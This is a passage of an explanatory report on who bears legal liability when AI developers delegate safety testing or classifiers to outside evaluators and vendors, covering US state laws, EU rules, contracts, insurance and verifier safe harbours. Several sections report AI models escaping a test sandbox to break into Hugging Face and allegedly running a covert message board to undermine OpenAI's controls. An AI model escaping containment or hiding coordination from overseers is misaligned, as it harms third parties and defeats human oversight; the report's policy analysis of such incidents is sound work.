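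California can seek up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might instead count one violation per person misled, which could produce a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. For a company as large as OpenAI, court-ordered changes could matter more than the penalties.

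None of these three lawsuits would compensate Hugging Face for its costs, and none names an outside evaluator as a defendant. The state's complaint does include 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let a plaintiff add defendants later. Because the Hugging Face test was OpenAI's own, the California case is unlikely to settle how a developer and an outside evaluator should share the blame.

### A vendor sued for its customers' decisions

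The employment case *Mobley v. Workday* is a better guide to whether someone can sue the supplier when a company delegates a check. Workday sells software that companies use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

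Workday argued that it was not Mobley's employer and didn't make hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California let much of the case continue. She reasoned that US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated their traditional job of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. He received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying, which suggested that no person had made the decision. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a simple tool like a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants without delegating the decision to the spreadsheet's maker.

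In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. These rulings concern whether and how the case can go forward and do not establish that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

A classifier that blocks messages on its own is more like Workday's screening tool, as the plaintiffs describe it, than like a spreadsheet. An evaluator that gives the developer a report and leaves the decision to them has a better argument that it only supplied information. But Lin's reasoning depended on laws that expressly cover agents, so a person harmed because a classifier missed a dangerous request would need another basis for holding the vendor liable, such as negligence.

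### What California and New York require about outside assessors

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties cover only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

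SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, and a developer could comply by reporting that it had used none. But a developer must follow its own framework. If it promises there to have every model tested by outsiders before release and then skips the testing, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives developers some reason to promise less.

Evaluators have no duties under SB 53. They don't have to be independent or competent, or report serious incidents they discover. They can report an incident voluntarily, because California must provide a reporting system that members of the public can use. But the whistleblower protections cover employees who work on certain safety risks and restrict what developers may do to them, so an evaluator's staff would probably not qualify.

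SB 53 gives limited protection to a developer that repeats an evaluator's mistake. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that published a respected evaluator's wrong result could rely on this exception if it had no reason to doubt the result. The exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

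New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it uses the same size thresholds as California's law and similar disclosure rules on outside assessment, but penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Individuals can't sue under the Act. It creates a state office that can issue further reporting rules.

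California and New York both considered requiring audits. In July 2025, an analysis for a California State Assembly committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them. New York's final version also dropped the audits that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states' laws require developers to disclose what outside assessors do, but don't regulate the assessors.

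### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable in California

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI apparently did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED also reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

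The first reason is mostly right. The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a category that requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
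- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The break-in injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it was not an incident of the first three kinds. But a deceptive model can trigger the reporting duty before it has hurt anyone.

KQED's second reason is too broad. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. KQED was also writing in July, before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings. LASST's complaint, which draws on those findings, alleges that the agents ran a covert message board inside OpenAI's systems. A regulator could argue that this was deception intended to undermine OpenAI's controls.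 The regulator would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Most of the incidents in Irregular's environment would fall into the same gap, since they also caused no known injuries. If someone had been injured, the duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic or another developer, even if Irregular had noticed the problem first. The developer has 15 days to report after discovering an incident, so if no contract requires the evaluator to tell the developer promptly, the state may hear about the incident late without anyone having broken SB 53.

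### Duties on the most powerful models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Regulators presume that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The model's provider is the company that puts it on the EU market, usually the developer. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft.

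Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year, while Meta refused. The Code goes further on outside testing than California's law does. Signatories must have independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

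A developer may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that relies on this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception could be important because few qualified evaluators are available.

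A provider that hires an evaluator keeps all its duties under Article 55. The provider must make sure the evaluation is good enough, and the Commission would pursue the provider if it wasn't. The Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it can't fine a private evaluator under these rules for poor work.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the penalties in California and New York. But the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A developer that carefully chose an evaluator and had no reason to doubt its report could argue that it was not negligent. That argument is harder for an EU bank to make, because the money-laundering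 rules make it fully liable for its contractor's actions.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission's fines don't compensate anyone, but a person injured in the EU may be able to claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which each member state must write into its national law. It replaces a 1985 directive but covers only products that first reach the market, or enter service, after 9 December 2026.

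The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Liability is strict, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court may also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These rules would help claimants when only the developer holds the evidence.

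Only individuals can claim under the Directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor a clinic that lost its vaccines could have used the Directive. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The Directive therefore offers little help to someone harmed by a test of an unreleased model, even if an evaluator in the EU ran it.

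EU product liability law could make classifier vendors liable for safety failures. Suppose the developer Hazel sells a chatbot in the EU with a safety classifier from the vendor Ivy. The chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about a medicine, the classifier fails to block it, and the user is badly hurt. Hazel is liable if the chatbot was defective. Ivy is also liable if its classifier was a defective component and made the chatbot defective.

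A purchased classifier very probably counts as a component. The Directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. This would cover a downloaded classifier and probably a hosted one, provided Hazel had agreed to the connection.

Whether the classifier was defective is a harder question, since even a good classifier misses some requests. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including what the vendor told customers and, if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. A safety classifier fits that description well, so Ivy might have more trouble defending a miss than the maker of an ordinary program would have defending a bug. However, a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. Ivy would have a good defence if Hazel had raised the threshold and the classifier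 would have blocked the advice at Ivy's default setting.

If both companies are liable, the user can collect the full amount from either. If Hazel pays €300,000, it can then pursue Ivy for a contribution under national law. A special rule applies to small software companies. If Ivy was a small enterprise when it supplied the classifier, and Hazel waived its claim in their contract, Hazel cannot recover anything from Ivy, though the user can still sue Ivy directly.

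The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If Hazel had used a volunteer's free classifier, Hazel would be liable for the defective chatbot but the volunteer would not. The outcome would be less clear if a large technology company had published the classifier for free, because a court might regard that as part of the company's business.

The Directive doesn't treat information as a product, so an evaluator's report isn't one. The Directive does cover digital services, but only when they are integrated into or connected with a product, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. An evaluator that tests a chatbot and writes a report doesn't supply any part of the chatbot. A user hurt because the evaluator missed a danger would have to sue the evaluator under ordinary national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed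 a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

The developer can't reduce what it owes the user by blaming the evaluator, because the Directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the damage. The Directive also gives the developer no recourse against the evaluator, who isn't liable under it, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with the evaluator or on national law. If the evaluator warned of the danger in a report before the release, the user could still use that report as evidence to help prove the defect.

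### What contracts can and cannot change

The developer and its suppliers can decide in advance who will bear the final cost of a failure, mainly through an indemnity. An indemnity might require the evaluator to cover any claim that arises from a test, even if the evaluator was careful, or only claims caused by the evaluator's negligence. Some also require the evaluator to pay for the developer's lawyers as soon as someone sues. A liability cap limits the total, although many contracts set a higher cap for indemnities or leave them uncapped.

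These terms don't bind the person who was hurt. Take the clinic that lost $400,000 worth of vaccines after the evaluator Birch carelessly tested the developer Alder's model. Suppose a court would hold Alder liable for Birch's mistake, and Birch has agreed to indemnify Alder, capped at $250,000. If the clinic sues Alder and wins, Alder pays $400,000, recovers $250,000 from Birch, and loses $150,000. If the clinic sues Birch instead and wins, Birch must pay the full $400,000, because the clinic never agreed to the cap. The clinic gets the same amount either way, but its choice of defendant changes how much each company loses.

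A liability cap may also be unenforceable between the companies themselves. California's Civil Code doesn't allow a party to exempt itself by contract from liability for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that this also prevents a party from limiting its damages for wilful injury. An evaluator that deliberately harmed a developer could not rely on a low cap, but one that only broke its contract probably could. The EU's Product Liability Directive likewise prevents companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person under its rules.

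A contract can't redirect a regulator's penalty either. If Anthropic broke SB 53 because an evaluator was slow to report an injury, California could penalise Anthropic, whatever the evaluator had promised. Anthropic might try to recover the penalty from the evaluator, but courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise to cover someone else's fine.

A developer may therefore need timely information from its suppliers as much as it needs an indemnity. Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach their own. Such a requirement would protect a customer of the developer or the evaluator, but the organisations hacked in Irregular's tests appear to have had no agreement of this kind with anyone involved.

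## The case for holding the developer fully responsible

Some scholars and campaigners want an injured person to be able to collect from the AI developer even when an outside evaluator or vendor made the mistake. In some versions of this rule, the developer could then seek repayment from the contractor. Several supporters would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in case the damages exceed what a developer can pay.

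### Control, incentives and the victim's position

The developer makes most of the choices that determine how much a delegated check can achieve. It picks the evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see and sets the deadline, which for Irregular was typically two or three days away. It also knows things outsiders can't find out, such as Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. After the tests, the developer decides whether to release the model, and it earns the revenue.

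The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that developers have exclusive control over a model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. This overstates their control over testing, since Irregular designed its own scenarios and ran the network. But Anthropic could have inspected that network or refused to use it, while Irregular could not have retrained Claude.

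Economists often favor placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) cites several studies that identify AI developers as that party, especially when the model is highly autonomous or the developer knows much more about it than the user does. These studies compare developers with the people and businesses that operate AI systems, not with evaluators, and an evaluator that built its own test network may well be able to seal it more cheaply than the developer could.

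A stronger argument for full responsibility is that it reduces the developer's incentive to choose a lenient evaluator. Suppose the developer Alder can hire Birch, which takes six weeks and often finds problems, or Juniper, which takes three days and rarely finds any. If a pass from either one reduced Alder's liability equally, Alder would do better to hire Juniper. If Alder has to pay for harm from whatever the evaluator misses, Birch's extra findings are worth money, because each might prevent a claim. Liability has this effect only if Alder expects victims to sue and win.

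Victims also cannot easily work out which company did what. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls proving negligence an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developer's lab. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

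If a contractor had built the test network, Hugging Face would have had even more work to do to work out who was responsible. Holding the developer fully responsible would spare a victim that extra work, but the victim would still need to know which developer to sue.

### How far the responsibility would go

The mildest version of full responsibility is a non-delegable duty to test safely. Under that duty, the clinic with the spoiled vaccines could collect from Alder for Birch's carelessness, but would get nothing if everyone had been careful and the model had escaped through an unknown flaw.

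The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. It classes their work as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or storing explosives. The bill isn't limited to released models, so it would apparently cover a catastrophe during a test. But it applies only if the harm includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The clinic's $400,000 loss would not qualify, and none of the known testing incidents of 2026 seems to have come close.

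Trout also proposes strict liability for catastrophic incidents, and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, but would make it exclusive and capped. Exclusive liability means victims can claim only from the developer. Nuclear law similarly directs claims to the operator of the reactor. Trout argues that exclusivity reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to the industry. A cap would keep premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make a developer any more careful.

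| | Must someone have been careless? | Can the victim also sue the evaluator? | Is there a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-delegable duty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute bill | No | Yes, under other laws | No |
| Trout's proposal | No | No | Yes |

A developer whose liability is capped is not fully responsible, because someone else bears the losses above the cap. Trout expects the government to handle risks too large to insure.

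### Decisions the developer would keep

Full responsibility would still let a developer hire outsiders. EU banks may use contractors to gather facts about customers, but they must make certain decisions themselves, such as whether to accept a customer. Applied to AI, that principle would leave the developer with these tasks, whoever does the testing:

- approving its safety policy and its overall assessment of the risks
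- setting the level of danger at which it will add safeguards or withhold a model
- judging how dangerous a particular model is, in light of the test results
- deciding whether to release the model, and to whom
- deciding whether outsiders may test the model with its safeguards reduced
- approving what its classifiers should block, and at what threshold
- reporting serious incidents to the authorities

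This list is an inference from banking law and not an existing rule for AI, although California already makes developers publish a safety framework and report certain incidents. In a related provision, the Future of Life Institute's bill counts a parent company as a developer if it has day-to-day authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of the models.

Banking law has no close equivalent to the decision about reduced safeguards, because an AI test that leaks can damage a stranger's property, while a contractor inspecting a passport is unlikely to.

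Outsiders could still advise on all of these matters. An evaluator might recommend against a release, and a classifier vendor might suggest a threshold. If the vendor's service had a fixed threshold, the developer would have to decide whether it was good enough for its product. The developer would also need to understand the advice well enough to reject it, or its approval would be a formality.

### How compulsory insurance would work

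Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wants the law to require developers to insure against the harm they cause to others. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he proposes that the government set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay. The government would not have to judge which models are safe.

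The insurer would make that judgement when setting the price. It could look at how much computing power the developer used in training, how the models did in safety tests and how widely the developer offered them. It could hire the same specialists who test models today. The policy could require precautions, and the insurer would keep monitoring the developer while the policy was in force. Commercial policies usually run for a year, but a major change, such as starting a new training run or publishing a model's weights, would trigger a reassessment.

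Weil prefers an insurer to an evaluator paid by the developer because an insurer loses money when it is wrong. An evaluator may damage its reputation if it misses a danger, but it may lose its next contract if it is too strict. An insurer that charges too little pays more in claims than it expected, and it loses the customer if it charges too much. Weil has the same objection to state-licensed verifiers if developers choose and pay them.

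Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods, began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because a fault would usually hurt the people who buy the goods, so they want serious testing. An AI model, by contrast, may hurt a company that has never dealt with the model's developer.

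Insurance could also reward developers for letting outsiders test their systems. Suppose a developer, Alder, must carry $1 billion of cover. After seeing thorough test results, an insurer puts the chance of a full payout at 1% a year, so it must charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected cost. If Alder refuses to let testers in, the insurer might assume 3% and charge at least $30 million. Letting them in would save Alder about $20 million a year, less the cost of the tests.

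The requirement would achieve much less if Alder could satisfy it with a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company, because no outside insurer would then have money at stake. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout recommends barring captives that insure only their parent, and would prefer a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the article.

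Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warn that insurance likely won't work without liability. If victims can seldom win, the insurer has few claims to pay. The standard of liability also matters. Courts in negligence cases often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so Trout expects an insurer to help its clients meet common practice but to have less reason to help them exceed it. Under strict liability, the insurer pays even if its client followed common practice.

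Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research CSIS cites, concluded that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making their customers more secure. Weil accepts that having money at stake is not enough, and would make developers bear part of each loss. CSIS blames the cyber insurers' failure on their lack of tools for checking customers' security, and recommends licensed verifiers to avoid repeating it with AI. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of such verifiers, sponsored the CSIS study.

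### What insurers cover now

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for US general liability policies in January 2026, and by September insurers had added it to thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). CSIS cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose cover because a plaintiff wrongly blamed AI.

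Other insurers see an opportunity. On 2 December the cyber insurer Coalition announced policy terms that explicitly cover some AI risks, as Insurance Journal reported in *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Specialist insurers also sell AI cover, usually capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because existing policies pay some claims. They may be right about ordinary business losses, which are much smaller than the catastrophes Trout and the Future of Life Institute have in mind.

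Developers themselves have limited insurance. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, less than a third of the property damage needed to trigger the Future of Life Institute's bill. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

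Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and for AI they have few. The losses they know about range from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong information from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's settlement, so an average is not much use. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of accidents. They only had to set a price at which they were willing to provide coverage, which they could do without knowing the exact risk.

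Trout's review of past cases partly supports this reply. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they had thought about, such as nuclear accidents, even when the odds were very uncertain. They did badly with dangers they had overlooked, including the September 11 attacks and pandemic business closures. Since the summer of 2026, insurers can hardly overlook the possibility that a model will escape from a test, but they may still overlook something worse.

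### Losses larger than any policy

Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 800 times as much, and thinks an AI catastrophe could be as costly. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

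An insurer that has promised $20 billion loses the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so the price of the policy won't reflect the difference. This makes the insurer's judgement less useful. Weil acknowledges the problem and would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Weil still expects some benefit from insurance, because stronger containment and closer monitoring help prevent both ordinary losses and catastrophes.

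In the US, each nuclear operator buys its own insurance, all operators contribute if an accident at any of them costs more than that insurance covers, and the government backs them. CSIS describes a similar system for AI from a July 2026 industry report whose co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would add tens of billions.

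Weil also supports making developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes, so that each has a stake in its rivals' precautions. This could be useful when several developers depend on one evaluator, because any developer that found a faulty test environment would have a financial reason to warn the others quickly.

Investors could also carry some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but cost investors their money if a specified disaster happens. All of these schemes need a clear definition of the event that triggers payment, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

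### Whether contractors would become careless

If the developer always pays, a contractor may have little reason to be careful unless the developer can recover the money from it. Suppose a contractor, Cedar, leaves the test network open, and the developer, Alder, has to compensate a clinic for the resulting harm. Under a non-delegable duty, Alder can claim from Cedar, so Cedar still has a reason to check its network. Alder can also refuse to hire uninsured contractors.

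The Future of Life Institute's bill would weaken that incentive in a catastrophe by voiding any contract that requires someone other than a developer to reimburse a developer for liability under the Act. The institute wants to stop developers from pushing liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. That is a good reason to protect a start-up that builds on Alder's model, but a poor one to protect Cedar, whose own engineer caused the leak. Victims could still sue Cedar for negligence, but few would bother if they could collect from Alder without proving that anyone was careless. Under Trout's exclusive liability, they couldn't sue Cedar at all.

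Alder would at least have a strong reason to supervise Cedar. It could inspect the network before every test and stop hiring Cedar after a serious mistake. Inspection would probably catch an open internet connection, but might not reveal that an engineer had forgotten to check whether an invented company name belonged to a real company. The threat to stop hiring Cedar is also weak when few other contractors are qualified.

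A narrower ban would answer most of this objection. It could protect businesses that only use a model, while letting the developer recover damages from an evaluator or contractor whose carelessness caused the harm.

### Whether developers would stop inviting outsiders

A developer that expects to pay for every failure might also prefer not to have its faults on record. Suppose Birch reports that Alder's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and Alder releases it anyway. An injured user's lawyer could use that report against Alder, so Alder might give evaluators less access next time. It could easily do so because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

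This danger is greater under negligence than under strict liability. In a negligence case, Birch's report may prove that Alder was careless, and without it Alder might have paid nothing. Under strict liability, Alder has to pay with or without the report, and reading it gives Alder a chance to fix the chatbot before anyone is hurt.

Strict liability would not remove the fear entirely, since the report could still support a regulator's fine or punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages in near-miss cases, where a developer's practices nearly caused a catastrophe. That would give developers a reason to be more careful, but also to keep outsiders away from anything that might look like a near miss.

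Legislators could require outside testing, as the EU's Code of Practice generally does for the developers that sign it. They could also make it safer for developers to report incidents. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents based on a US aviation system that gives pilots confidentiality and some protection from enforcement when they report near misses. Congress could prevent plaintiffs from obtaining the reports that companies submit. If it protected only the reports, and not the test results behind them, victims would keep most of the evidence they need.

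## The case for protecting developers who rely on an approved evaluator

Some scholars and legislators would rather reward developers with legal protection for accepting outside scrutiny. A government would license private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, to certify developers that meet certain safety outcomes. If someone later sued a certified developer, its protection could range from using the certificate as evidence in its defence to full immunity.

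California and Connecticut both passed laws on these verifiers in 2026. Neither law gives certified developers immunity, although California's bill originally did.

### From regulatory markets to a safe harbour

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the underlying idea, which she called regulatory markets. As Weil summarises it, AI developers would have to pay for oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold accountable for safety standards. In a 2023 paper, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagined several private regulators competing in each field. A developer would have to choose one but could compare their cost and efficiency and switch.

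Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made the scheme voluntary and added a safe harbour as the reason to join. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that has turned his proposal into model legislation. His version has five main parts:

- Licensing: a commission of officials and outside appointees licenses the verifiers, audits them periodically and can revoke their licences. It judges whether they are competent and independent but does not write their standards.
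- Outcomes: the verifiers' standards aim to prevent physical injury and the loss of property. Legislators could later set measurable targets, such as a number of damaging incidents.
- Certification: a certificate covers the whole company, including its internal procedures, rather than a single model. The verifier audits the company once a year.
- Protection: nobody can sue a certified developer in tort for harm that someone else caused by misusing its model.
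- Loss of protection: the safe harbour does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The verifier can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer certified by that verifier loses protection.

Suppose a criminal gets a dangerous request past the safety classifier of Alder, a certified developer, and uses the answer to wipe a dentist's records. Under the safe harbour, the dentist could sue the criminal but not Alder. The safe harbour would therefore matter a lot for classifier failures, since the requests a classifier misses often come from customers misusing the model.

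Even with the safe harbour, Alder would be liable for injuries on its premises, violations of consumer protection or civil rights statutes, and harm from its own use of its models. The last category would include a model escaping from a secure environment inside the company and attacking strangers.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. The safe harbour might apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. A liability cap, by contrast, protects a developer from the largest losses. Another option is a presumption of reasonable care for every claim, though Ball expects fewer developers would join for that.

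### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, went further than Ball's proposal. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill and Fathom sponsored it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have designated verifiers for three years at a time. If a verifier had certified a model before the model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

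The defence also protected businesses that used a certified model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts it on the road anyway, where it kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover anything from the company or the system's developer.

Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because of the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, complaining that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear and that the bill excluded the industry from the verifiers.

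In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The presumption was still in the bill in May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026, it was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which instead described a new state commission to designate the verifiers.

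The commission was later dropped from the bill too. The final bill passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 53 to 4, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as verifiers. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If somebody sues, an audit that follows the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

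California's audits may also be narrower than what supporters of verification had in mind. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom called verification an independent crash test of AI products, as opposed to an audit of whether a lab kept its word. The California law defines an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

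### Connecticut's pilot and the bill in Congress

Connecticut has kept more of the original idea. Under section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with up to five verifiers. A developer can use a verifier's certificate as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the state approved the verifier to assess that kind of harm. The certificate is not admissible when the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case.

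In Connecticut, verifiers do much of the work of setting outcomes, although supporters usually describe the government as setting them and the verifiers as checking them. An organization applying to be a verifier proposes which risks it will assess, what level of each is acceptable and how to measure it. The department then decides whether to approve the applicant and defines the scope of its program in an agreement. Each verifier could therefore propose a different level of acceptable risk.

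Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the model. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. If Congress made verification compulsory, it would not need to offer immunity to attract developers.

The effect of a certificate in an injured person's lawsuit varies widely:

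| Proposal or law | Effect of the certificate or audit | When the developer loses the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's main proposal | Blocks tort claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or withdrawal of the certificate |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Blocks claims for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Court presumes that the developer took due care | Contrary evidence that the court accepts |
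| Connecticut's pilot | Developer can use it as evidence | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, material misrepresentation or failure to make a required correction |
| SB 813 as signed | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | No specific exceptions |

The presumption in the May 2025 bill would have protected developers less than it might seem. A person who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. Once the injured person produced convincing evidence of carelessness, the presumption would no longer have applied, and the case would have continued much like any other. The presumption would probably have served mainly to end weak cases early.

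### Why supporters want protection

Ball's argument begins with doubts about courts. If negligence law governs AI development, he expects judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first substantive standards, in whatever cases come up. Most tort claims end in dismissal or settlement, so they create no precedent for developers to follow. Ball also worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months while it competes with China.

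Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business's use of Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company for the victim to sue, even if it had little to do with the harm.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, though a power company may be liable if its own neglected line starts a fire. People can use AI for almost anything, so nearly every misuse is foreseeable in some sense. Ball therefore sees no natural limit to a duty to prevent foreseeable misuse.

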